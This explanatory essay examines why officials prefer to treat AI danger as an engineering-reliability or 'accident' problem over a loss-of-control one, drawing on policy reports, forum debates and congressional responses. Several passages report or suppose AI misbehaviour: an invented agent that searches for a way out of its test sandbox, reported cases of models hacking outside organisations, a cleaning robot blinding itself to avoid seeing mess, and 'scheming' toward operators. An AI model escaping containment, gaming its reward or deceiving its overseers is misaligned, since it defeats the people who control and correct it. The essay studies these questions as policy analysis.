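# Why officials find it easier to accept AI danger as an engineering-reliability problem

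## What does it mean to present AI danger as a reliability problem?

Many people who warn governments about AI use a reliability framing. They describe AI as an engineer would describe an aircraft or a chemical plant, as a complicated product that sometimes fails and that testing, standards and records of past failures can make safer. In the more alarming loss-of-control framing, advanced AI systems escape human direction, and human extinction may be the result. People who brief governments commonly believe that officials (anyone who makes or carries out public policy, from a senator to a procurement officer) accept the reliability framing more readily.

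A frame is a way of describing a problem that makes some causes, culprits and remedies stand out more than others. In the communication scholar Robert Entman's much-cited definition, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ..." in a way that promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those responsible and what to do. Entman (1993) located frames in the receiver and the wider culture as well as in the sender and the text, so an official who has spent ten years on aviation safety already has one before reading a briefing paper. A frame need not contain any false statements, since two honest people can pick different true facts about the same event.

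Presenting AI danger as a reliability problem means choosing facts about systems that fail by accident and describing them in the vocabulary of safety engineering. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm. A *failure* happens when a system does not do what its makers intended, and an *accident* is a failure that does damage. *Incident* is a looser word for any event worth recording, including near misses. Engineers *test* to find failures before the public encounters them. *Assurance* is the evidence and argument, usually from tests, audits and documents, that justify confidence in a system for a stated use.

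Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe the routine of safety engineering, in which engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. They also point out that if AI safety is simply a branch of safety engineering, it excludes both theoretical work on why a capable system might seek resources and power and proposals to license developers according to the computing power they use. They are writing about a research field, but the same exclusion can happen in a ministry, where it is hard to get anyone to take responsibility for a worry that nobody can turn into a test.

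Four other framings compete for officials' attention.

| Framing | What goes wrong | Who is at fault | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A system fails in a way nobody intended | Designers and operators who were careless or in a hurry | Testing, standards, incident reporting |
| Loss of control | Advanced systems pursue aims of their own and people cannot stop them | Developers who build what they cannot steer | A halt or a cap on development, preferably by international agreement |
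| Deliberate misuse | Someone does harm with a system that works | The attacker, or an oppressive government | Limits on access, security, policing |
| Rights and fairness | A system discriminates, spies on people or entrenches existing power | The companies and agencies that deploy it | Legal rights, redress, refusal of some uses |
| Race with China | A rival state gets ahead | The rival, and domestic rules that slow the work | Faster development, export controls, lighter regulation |

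In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants development unleashed, and the Distributed AI Research Institute concentrates on present injustice. They argue that each outlook narrows the range of policies that seem possible. With one text per camp, the comparison illustrates the outlooks but cannot show how officials respond to them. It includes no reliability text, perhaps because that framing usually appears in technical reports with recommendations rather than in manifestos.

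The rows of the table overlap in practice. For example, if a face-recognition error leads to a false arrest, an engineer would call it an accident, while a civil-rights lawyer would call it an injustice.

### From a novel's afterword to a definition

The accident idea began far from product testing. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Marvin Minsky (1984), one of the founders of AI research, expected that people would one day stop writing step-by-step programs and simply tell computers what they wanted. He thought this dangerous because the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they expose themselves to "accidents and incidents", and they may find out too late that the servant misread the wish. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw. He added that once people built programs that made themselves ever more powerful,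 "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for the machines to put their own goals ahead of human ones, which amounts to a loss of control. (Minsky considerably revised the web version of the afterword, but both phrases also appear in the "Society of Mind" version, which bears the same date.)

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also spoke of AI danger as an accident. In *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an article the University of Cambridge published in November 2012, the philosopher Huw Price recalled Tallinn saying that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The remark is secondhand, and it shows only that people who feared the worst from AI were already calling that outcome an accident.

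Four years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the word a technical meaning, defining an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise from the "poor design" of an AI system in real use. "Unintended" excludes misuse, and "poor design" puts a cause into the definition before anyone has investigated the event. The researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left those subjects to others.

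"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. The designers may give the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because the objective doesn't cover vases, or switches off its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. They may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, for example, but it cannot ask someone about every object. Accidents can also come from learning, as when the robot experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carries habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

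This framing is deliberately ordinary. Public discussion had focused on superintelligent machines, but Amodei and colleagues advised fellow researchers that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", since doing so invites imprecise speculation. Yet their definition of accidents sets no upper limit on harm, which is why *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, a 2017 essay that recommended the phrase "AI accidents" to campaigners, could place a self-driving car crash and a runaway superintelligence on one scale. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three problems from *Concrete Problems* with real cases to find what the original scheme misses.

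### Two pitches written for officials

Two documents show how the accident idea is presented to government readers. Both predate ChatGPT, and the AI they discuss consists of image recognisers, autopilots and control software, with no general-purpose agents.

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig addressed the national security community and started from its own goal of technological superiority. The United States pursues superiority partly to deter enemies, but he argued that deterrence reduces attacks and does nothing about accidents. Complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies, including synthetic biology and AI, will produce accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage. Superiority makes this worse, because rivals soon acquire what America invents and are likely to spend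 less on safety.

Danzig also attacked the common reassurance that a human will always be "in the loop". If machines gather, sort and merge all the data an officer uses to make a decision, the officer is not an independent check on the machines. Present-day readers may misread his subtitle, *Managing Loss of Control*, which refers mainly to the security establishment occasionally losing control of what it had made, rather than to machines turning on their makers. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, treats SkyNet, the hostile military AI of the *Terminator* films, as an extreme case and simple error as far more likely.

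Danzig wanted the Pentagon to shift some of its planning effort from hostile acts to unintended ones, design systems that recover well from failure, and use red teams, groups whose job is to attack a plan from outside. The hardest of his proposals was for it to work with its opponents on shared reporting systems, controls and treaties, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War. He reprinted a checklist of six questions that Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, used before launching new programmes. The questions cover how fast a rival could weaponise the technology, whether the United States would regret a leak, and how foreign intelligence might misread the work, but none is about malfunction. Danzig was raising the subject of accidents with people used to thinking about adversaries. The guest list for the launch fits that, since CNAS put him beside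 a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a programme manager from IARPA and an office director from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

Arnold and Toner (2021) wrote *AI Accidents* more for Congress and the civilian agencies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it. Arnold and Toner granted that deliberate misuse of AI is a real risk but asked policymakers to worry about fragility too, because companies, hospitals, utilities and armies were putting error-prone systems into critical roles. They described three kinds of failure. In a robustness failure, unfamiliar input causes the system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In an assurance failure, a narrower sense of "assurance" than the general one, people cannot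 adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

The argument rests mainly on a dozen invented scenarios. In one, missile-defence software mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for an attack and fires interceptors, and China retaliates. In another, a factory optimiser told to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line overheats the chip-making machines so that no chips reach the line. Competitive pressure, which also drives the race framing, is listed among the causes of accidents, with the Boeing 737 MAX as the example.

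Their requests were modest and specific: share information about accidents and near misses, on the model of the aviation incident database; fund safety research; build standards and testing capacity, including a national AI testbed; and cooperate across borders, possibly even with China. They acknowledged that testing has limits, because modern systems have too many possible behaviours for anyone to test them all. They came close to the loss-of-control framing when they wrote that an AI system might actively resist control because it learned to do so in training. Their example was an autopilot whose stabilisation feature dampens the pilots' commands until the plane crashes, a kind of disaster any transport committee would recognise.

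### One hazard, written twice

Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, leaves the sealed environment in which a company is testing it. The case is invented. An adviser who favours the reliability framing might write this:

> On 4 March an AI agent under test at an American company connected to an outside server and copied files from it. A contractor had misconfigured the gateway that should have sealed off the test, and nobody read the monitoring alert for six hours. The company has no written procedure for checking that its tests are sealed off. The standards agency should publish one, companies should report such escapes within three days, and Congress should fund independent test facilities in the next budget.

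An adviser who favours the loss-of-control framing might write this about the same morning:

> On 4 March an AI agent under test at an American company escaped the environment meant to contain it. Nobody had told it to leave, but leaving helped it finish its task, so it searched for a way out and found one. The company noticed six hours later. It cannot reliably set the aims of such systems, and the next version, due in the autumn, will be better at searching. If that one escapes, the company may not get it back. The government should seek the power to stop the training of more capable systems until their makers show they can control them, and should open talks with other states on a common limit.

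Every fact about 4 March in both paragraphs could be true at once, but the two versions give different causes. The reliability version gives a gateway as the cause and leaves out the agent's search for an exit. In the loss-of-control version, the causes are that search and the makers' inability to set the agent's aims, and the gateway is left out. A regulator can fine a company that had no procedure, but if the fault lies in building systems that nobody can steer, a company with perfect paperwork is just as guilty as one with none.

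The reliability remedies resemble what agencies have done for other products, and they let the company carry on. The loss-of-control remedies would have the official stop a profitable activity, probably without the power to do so. Action on reliability can also wait for the next budget, while the timing of action on loss of control depends on the company's release schedule.

Repairing the gateway and running the test again could help to separate the explanations. If the agent stays inside, the reliability paragraph was probably right about the cause, at least for that agent. If it gets out another way, the gateway was only the easiest route. That result can still be described in reliability terms (Arnold and Toner would call it a specification failure), but an official who had read only about the contractor would have little reason to order the second test.

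### Which officials?

Different kinds of officials advance and get into trouble for different reasons. Voters and party leaders reward legislators for benefits the legislators can claim credit for, and punish them for looking foolish or disloyal. Legislators' staff advance by finding safe, usable ideas and get into trouble for embarrassing their boss. Political appointees rise by delivering their leader's programme in the few years they have, and fall over scandals and open disagreement with it. Career civil servants earn trust by running lawful, steady programmes, and get into trouble over failures that an auditor or a court can trace to a step they skipped. Defence and intelligence personnel advance through readiness and good warning, and their careers suffer when an adversary surprises them or an accident kills people on their own side.

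These descriptions of the jobs are only rough, but they suggest that a single pitch will not suit everyone. Danzig's opening on deterrence makes sense for defence personnel. A testbed that Congress can fund and name gives a legislator something to take credit for.

Explanations of why the reliability framing appeals to these groups often give four reasons. It sounds nonpartisan, since no party favors unsafe machines. It doesn't sound like science fiction, because people have seen software fail and cars crash. It matches what agencies already do when they certify, inspect and investigate. And it suggests remedies that officials know, such as standards, audits and incident reports.

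Officials could find it easier to treat AI danger as a reliability problem whether or not that framing is true. They might accept it because AI does fail much as other engineered products do and responds to the same treatment. They might also accept it because it is comfortable, since it admits a danger without requiring anyone to halt an industry or contemplate extinction. Both explanations could hold at once, for different hazards. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets out at least one technical point that supports critics who think "accident" is the wrong word. Software safety engineering relies on people having explicitly programmed the structure that controls a system, but a machine-learning system learns that structure in training. In large models, the structure is stored in numerical weights that people cannot readily interpret.

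## How does accident language avoid the charge of science fiction?

Anyone who warns a government meeting that AI could escape human control risks immediate embarrassment if the room laughs, and the colleagues who remember it include some who decide on promotions. If the warning is right, everyone benefits, but perhaps years later and without the person who gave it getting credit. An official who thinks the danger is real can therefore still reasonably decide to let someone else raise it.

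Silence then leads to more silence, and the stigma persists even if nobody would ridicule the concern. Suppose that four of the eight people in a meeting privately worry about loss of control, and each assumes that the others would laugh. Nobody mentions the worry, the minutes leave it out, and the four leave with more reason to think that no serious person shares it.

Lee Sharkey, who later researched the inner workings of neural networks, made a version of this argument in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, which his website dates to 1 October 2017. He thought that most policy organisations contain a mix of sceptics, worried people and newcomers, which makes it socially difficult to talk frankly about superintelligence. He expected this difficulty to be worst where rank matters, as it does in governments. He wrote "if it exists" of the difficulty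 and offered no survey or interviews to show that it does.

### The 2017 proposal

Sharkey objected to the phrase "AI risk". The phrase literally covers accidents, misuse and mass unemployment, but campaigners often used it to mean a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine. He argued that a vague phrase makes people think of the most vivid example, so newcomers who heard "AI risk" pictured a film and stopped listening. He called this "dismissal by science fiction". The phrase also created needless opposition, because sceptics who worried about crashes and biased software ended up arguing against "AI risk" even though they agreed with the campaigners about most of the actual risks.

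He recommended "AI accidents" instead, using Amodei and colleagues' definition. The phrase was supposed to work in stages, first by removing the villain. Machines in films usually hate people, but an accident needs no malice, only a very capable machine with a badly designed objective.

A speaker who describes AI danger in terms of accidents can point to things that have happened. Sharkey's examples in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* include racially biased algorithms in the justice system and the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A listener may dispute how much AI contributed to the Flash Crash but cannot call it fiction.

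The speaker then gives more severe examples. A housekeeping robot, told to cook something for dinner, cooks the cat. An AI with a profit target helps to start a war because war is profitable. The most extreme example is the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. At each step, the listener only has to accept a somewhat worse version of the previous example.

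Finally, accident language makes it easier to get extreme risks onto a committee's agenda. If the agenda lists "risks from superintelligence", someone had to ask for that item and put up with the funny looks. If it lists "AI accidents", and accidents have no upper limit, the largest ones are already included, and anyone who wants to leave them out has to say so, give a reason and bear some of the embarrassment. Sharkey called this making the subject "an opt-out discussion item, rather than opt in".

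Some officials now argue this way. In a letter published by the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, lawmakers ask Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings. They start with AI models that left their testing environments, including three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations. They then move on to hospitals and banks, call the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine", and end with "a much larger catastrophe". Casar also supports banning superintelligence, so he isn't using the incidents to avoid the larger subject.

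The scale is weak near the top. After the Flash Crash, regulators investigated and brought in new trading halts, but nobody would be left to investigate the paperclip accident. The last step therefore differs in more than size, and a listener can reasonably accept every lower step without accepting it. The agenda argument is also less secure than it looks. A chair who accepts "AI accidents" can spend the whole hour on car crashes without ever proposing to strike out superintelligence, and the opt-out keeps the large accidents on the agenda only if somebody notices that they are missing.

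### Objections from people on the same side

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people already worried about advanced AI, raised several objections in the comments. The most serious, from one commenter, was that the phrase would hide the real claim behind a milder one, because nearly everyone wants to prevent accidents but may be thinking of self-driving cars. The commenter compared this to a "motte-and-bailey", a debating trick in which someone makes an ambitious claim and retreats to one that is easier to defend when challenged. Speakers would seem less strange, but only by blurring the two claims.

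Another reader said that "AI accidents" suggested robots bumping into things, and wondered how a student opening a journal on AI safety would know whether to expect that or machines with the wrong goals. A defender of the essay, who admitted to being "probably invested" in the proposal, replied that few people would confuse the two for long. That reply is more convincing for students, who read the whole journal, than for ministers, who may hear only the phrase.

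Another objection was that the new phrase would soon acquire the old stigma. Linguists call this a euphemism treadmill, in which the polite replacement for a tainted word becomes tainted too and speakers need another. The reply was that this could happen, but that it was no reason to give up on a better term.

The phrase "AI accident" is socially safe in good part because it doesn't mention outcomes such as human extinction. If officials come to understand that it includes extinction, it will probably sound as strange as the phrase it replaced, and if they never do, the campaigner has not communicated the danger. A reader who found the phrase too weak suggested "global catastrophic AI accidents" or "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system", and the reply to the second was that it invited the science-fiction reading again.

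A later forum post, *Proposal*, suggested one way round this. It recommends using "accident risk" alongside "existential risk" and compares the terms in two invented conversations. When Bob says he is worried about existential risk, Alice assumes he means misuse, and his comparisons with nuclear explosions don't help her. When he says "accident risk", she thinks of a car crash or an industrial accident and asks whether more laboratory testing would help. Bob then tells her that even testing is risky and that the damage could exceed a nuclear explosion's. The post puts the chance that Alice looks further into the subject at roughly 10% in the first conversation and 30% in the second, but these are guesses about an invented character. Because Bob states the scale himself, he avoids the charge of concealment, though Alice may still decide he is mad.

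One commenter on that post rejected the word "accident" altogether. Campaigners fear that a powerful system would choose to destroy humanity, which the commenter thought was closer to war. Another disliked the implication that AI is safe unless something goes wrong, but thought "accident" was the best way most people have to understand the danger.

### What happened when people raised it

Few people who argue about stigma have tested it by meeting officials. Orpheus, a user of the forum LessWrong who worked on policy at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in 2023, did so. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written conversation with another user, describes the roughly 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held with staffers in May and June of that year. Orpheus had expected to hear that extinction sounded like science fiction. Instead, most staffers had no firm opinion and were glad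 that someone would answer basic questions about AI. Some volunteered thoughts of their own, including a worry about "SkyNet-like AIs".

Orpheus was careful about what this proved, because staffers have to be polite to visitors. What they did afterwards was better evidence. Some introduced Orpheus to colleagues, some sent draft work, and a few arranged introductions to members of Congress, two in all. Only about four staffers both cared a great deal about extinction and could help with legislation. Many others found the danger plausible and were pleased that somebody was working on it, but had no plans to do anything themselves. They were held back by other priorities rather than by ridicule.

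Even so, Orpheus usually played down loss of control by including it in a longer list of threats, and later regretted that. The pressure to do so came largely from colleagues. One fairly prominent person in AI governance had asked Orpheus not to go to Congress at all, and Orpheus thought the culture among AI policy people in Washington discouraged bluntness. At least in these meetings, the speakers expected more ridicule than they got. Accident language may partly protect speakers from ridicule they have only imagined, though private meetings with junior staff can't show what a senator would risk saying on television.

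Six months later the Senate held a private forum entitled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The last part of that title already sounded like science fiction. In her written statement, Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, criticised the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the *Financial Times*. She compared the fear of such AI with some people's earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider has since run without doing so. She also quoted a satirical headline in which CERN researchers apologise for destroying five parallel universes.

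The comparison is funny but not very close. CERN could answer the black-hole fear by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, without destroying it. No such record exists for machines more capable than people, and Omaar herself accepted that policymakers cannot know which group of experts is right. She mainly objected to apocalyptic religious language, which she thought hindered good-faith efforts to deal with the risks.

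This is a weaker argument for plainer words such as "accident" than it sounds, because Omaar's own list of ways God-like AI might destroy humanity starts with "Accidents", followed by misuse and structural disruption. The word did not make the scenario respectable when it was used alongside talk of extinction, which is roughly what the forum's euphemism objection predicts. Omaar proposed that governments study the question through an institute modelled on the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence, which would define human-level AI, devise tests for it and plan whom to notify if it appeared.

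### Flying objects and flight safety

American military pilots had a similar problem with UFOs. Pilots who reported one risked ridicule from their squadron, so commanders and analysts lost information about objects in the airspace where their crews trained. The Navy set up a standard way of reporting them in March 2019, and the Air Force adopted it in November 2020. Officials called the objects "unidentified aerial phenomena", a term with less stigma than "UFO".

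In June 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its *Preliminary Assessment: Unidentified Aerial Phenomena*. It covered 144 reports from government sources dating back to 2004, and could explain one of them with high confidence, as a large deflating balloon. Aviators and analysts had described colleagues disparaging people who saw such things, reported them or tried to discuss them. The assessment said this stigma had eased since senior figures began to take the subject seriously in public, but that the risk to reputation might still keep many observers silent. It treated the objects mainly as a flight-safety problem, counting 11 reports of near misses, and said some might also pose a challenge to national security.

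Reports rose quickly, and by the end of August 2022 the intelligence office had 510, including 247 new ones and 119 older ones that had come to light since the first assessment. Its analysts said reduced stigma was part of the reason, along with a better understanding of the possible dangers. The new label doesn't explain the whole increase, because Congress, the press and the new reporting procedure were also encouraging reports. Analysts initially attributed more than half of the 366 additional reports to balloons, drones and clutter such as birds or plastic bags.

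The label also did not change what people believed about aliens or keep the subject out of Congress. In July 2023 a former intelligence officer, David Grusch, told a House subcommittee under oath that the government had recovered non-human craft and remains, which the Pentagon denied. Flight safety gave pilots a respectable reason to report sightings, but what they had seen remained an open question.

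The label worked partly because people could use it without accepting any theory of what the objects were. Pilots need to report anything an aircraft could hit, whether it is a drone, a balloon or something stranger. "AI accident" is less neutral because its definition already blames poor design. The closest equivalent in AI would be a duty to report every case in which a system leaves its test environment, whatever the suspected cause. Such a rule would also need incidents to cover. Pilots had already seen the objects they were asked to report, while in 2017 loss of control was only a forecast. By the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, officials had real events to record.

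### How much stigma is left?

Some members of Congress stopped worrying about film references well before that. At a House hearing in June 2025 on competition with China, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". According to an account that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, he meant it literally. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asking whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its own systems. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. An article on Rep. Min's website describes a roundtable in April 2026 at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering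 our own destruction". Crane didn't need the word "accident" to raise the danger, though one panellist didn't think AI was going to kill anyone in the room.

Several people have tried to count such members, using different criteria. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post from January 2026, found roughly 20 who took seriously artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Some of them, such as the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about China developing it first. The post used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and warned that the results were subjective and noisy. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast that reads such posts aloud, adds that the search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, whose silence may reflect indifference as easily as fear.

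By the summer the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, was tracking 40 current members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. That is still only about 7% of the total. Advocates had been lobbying the rest, and ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, says it has given more than 100 briefings to members and their staff.

Then in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees agreed with him. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Days before Coxon's post, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban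 on superintelligent AI* (2026) had described Senator Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright.

Solender also found a committee's senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. So people who make such predictions can still lose credibility with someone who has power over an agenda. But this lawmaker asked for anonymity. Politicians in Washington often do, so the request may not mean much, though in 2017 Sharkey expected the believers to be the ones who kept quiet. By December, the Associated Press could write in its own voice that AI models had "gone rogue" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

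Nearly all this evidence concerns elected politicians, who have the least to fear from a superior and may win votes with a frightening speech. Sharkey's argument was about hierarchies, and no comparable count exists for civil servants or military officers. An analyst in a ministry may find the subject just as awkward as before, even while senators discuss it on television.

The executive branch has meanwhile adopted the most ridiculed term of all, "super intelligence." On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old words, and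 the order sets no penalty for noncompliance. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it can cover software as simple as a spam filter. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can enact.

Trump meant the word as praise. His spokeswoman Liz Huston said in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the name should reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunities". In October Trump wrote that the White House regarded people who still said "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does much of the government's work on testing AI, announced that it was changing its vocabulary. 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site relaying the state news agency RIA Novosti, reported that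 the Pentagon had renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that a month after the order, Pentagon and national laboratory researchers still said "AI" in meetings and then hesitantly corrected themselves, and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the same slip.

An official can now write "super intelligence" in a memo without looking foolish, but the word has lost much of its use as a warning. Campaigners use it to mean a machine far beyond the best human minds, while federal agencies use it for what they called "AI" in August. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it, Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, had to explain to readers that he didn't mean the word in the president's sense. A proposal to ban superintelligence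 can now sound like a proposal to ban ordinary AI, such as spam filters. Such a proposal also contradicts a president who has declared himself "100 percent in favor", which a political appointee may find more dangerous than being laughed at.

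## Why does it sound nonpartisan, and does it stay that way?

Officials also avoid subjects that sound like the other party's cause. Accident prevention seems to carry little of that risk because it looks like a *valence issue*, one on which nearly everyone wants the same end and parties argue about competence instead of goals. The political scientist Donald Stokes introduced the idea in 1963, while criticising theories that placed parties and voters on a line from left to right. Such a line suits taxation, because people want different tax levels, but it doesn't suit corruption. When Republicans attacked corruption in Harry Truman's administration during the 1952 election, one of Stokes's examples, they didn't need to persuade anyone that corruption was bad.

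AI accidents seem to work the same way. No party wants a hospital's software to fail. The person at fault is typically a rushed designer or an operator who skipped a check, and neither represents a party. People can agree that a product should do what its makers claim without holding any view on race, policing or corporate power, but they need to share some of an advocate's views on those subjects to agree that a face-recognition error is an injustice.

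The 1952 election also shows how partisan a valence issue can get. Everyone agreed that corruption was bad, so the accusation hurt, and the Democrats lost the White House. Talk of AI accidents is therefore likely to be least partisan while accidents are small or hypothetical. After a serious one, people will ask who was in charge. Agreement that accidents are bad also doesn't settle how much to give up to avoid them. Two legislators who both want fewer AI accidents can still disagree about whether to delay a product for six months to prevent one.

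### How "safety" became a partisan word

Britain's Conservative government launched its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Labour kept the institute after winning power the following July. On 14 February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, although his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

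The institute outlived the government that founded it, as one would expect with a valence issue. But every danger on Kyle's list involves someone who means to do harm. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The official justification had moved from reliability towards deliberate misuse, but the institute's work changed less. In July 2025, after it was renamed, it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced systems acting as their developers intend.

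In the United States the word "safety" met open hostility. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety, which had been the theme of an earlier conference, as Nover (2025) reports in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building. The first things he wanted built were "reliable power plants", so he evidently did not object to reliability itself. In another passage, transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he promises to block hostile foreign adversaries and to "safeguard American AI".

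The Trump administration then took the word "safety" out of the name of the American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement, which removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and added a request to help reduce ideological bias. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. The renamed centre would nonetheless check that AI systems met national security standards.

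Lutnick's complaint helps explain what had happened to the word "safety". By 2025 "AI safety" named a programme as well as a goal. People associated it with an international summit, a Biden executive order and work on bias and misinformation that many Republicans regarded as censorship. A Republican could therefore want AI to work properly and still dislike everything called "AI safety".

Testing survived the change of administration because the renamed centre is still responsible for arranging voluntary tests with companies, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The word "standards" survived because it can mean either technical specifications that industry welcomes or rules that it resents. "Security" did best and is now part of the British institute's name. The word implies an enemy, as Vance's speech also did, and voters of both parties can agree on a foreign enemy. Fairness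 and bias did worst, since both governments dropped them.

"Safety" itself came back into official use within about a year, usually paired with another word. In July 2026 the White House was in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary "safety and security" standards, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November a cross-party group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its founders plan to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, assessing the causes and informing Congress. Republicans had already accepted the words "security" and "innovation".

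### What Republicans and Democrats have signed together

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident".

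The bill's definition of that phrase begins with "a loss-of-control scenario", though the phrase itself could come from an aviation form. The definition also covers "scheming behavior", meaning an AI system deceiving the people who design or operate it. The programme would help Congress to judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity", and would draw up options that include nationalisation. A dull term that already covers the largest dangers is roughly what Sharkey hoped for in 2017. The definition is also very wide, because a system counts as out of control if it merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, as a good deal of ordinary faulty software does.

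The bill had not come to a vote a year later, when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for one. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their claim that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger to computer networks. Solender counts their letter among several bipartisan efforts that September, and adds that Congress tends to start cooperating again in a crisis. Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to their own leaders the same week. They asked for laws to strengthen "oversight, security, and transparency", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They also called the summer's incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes".

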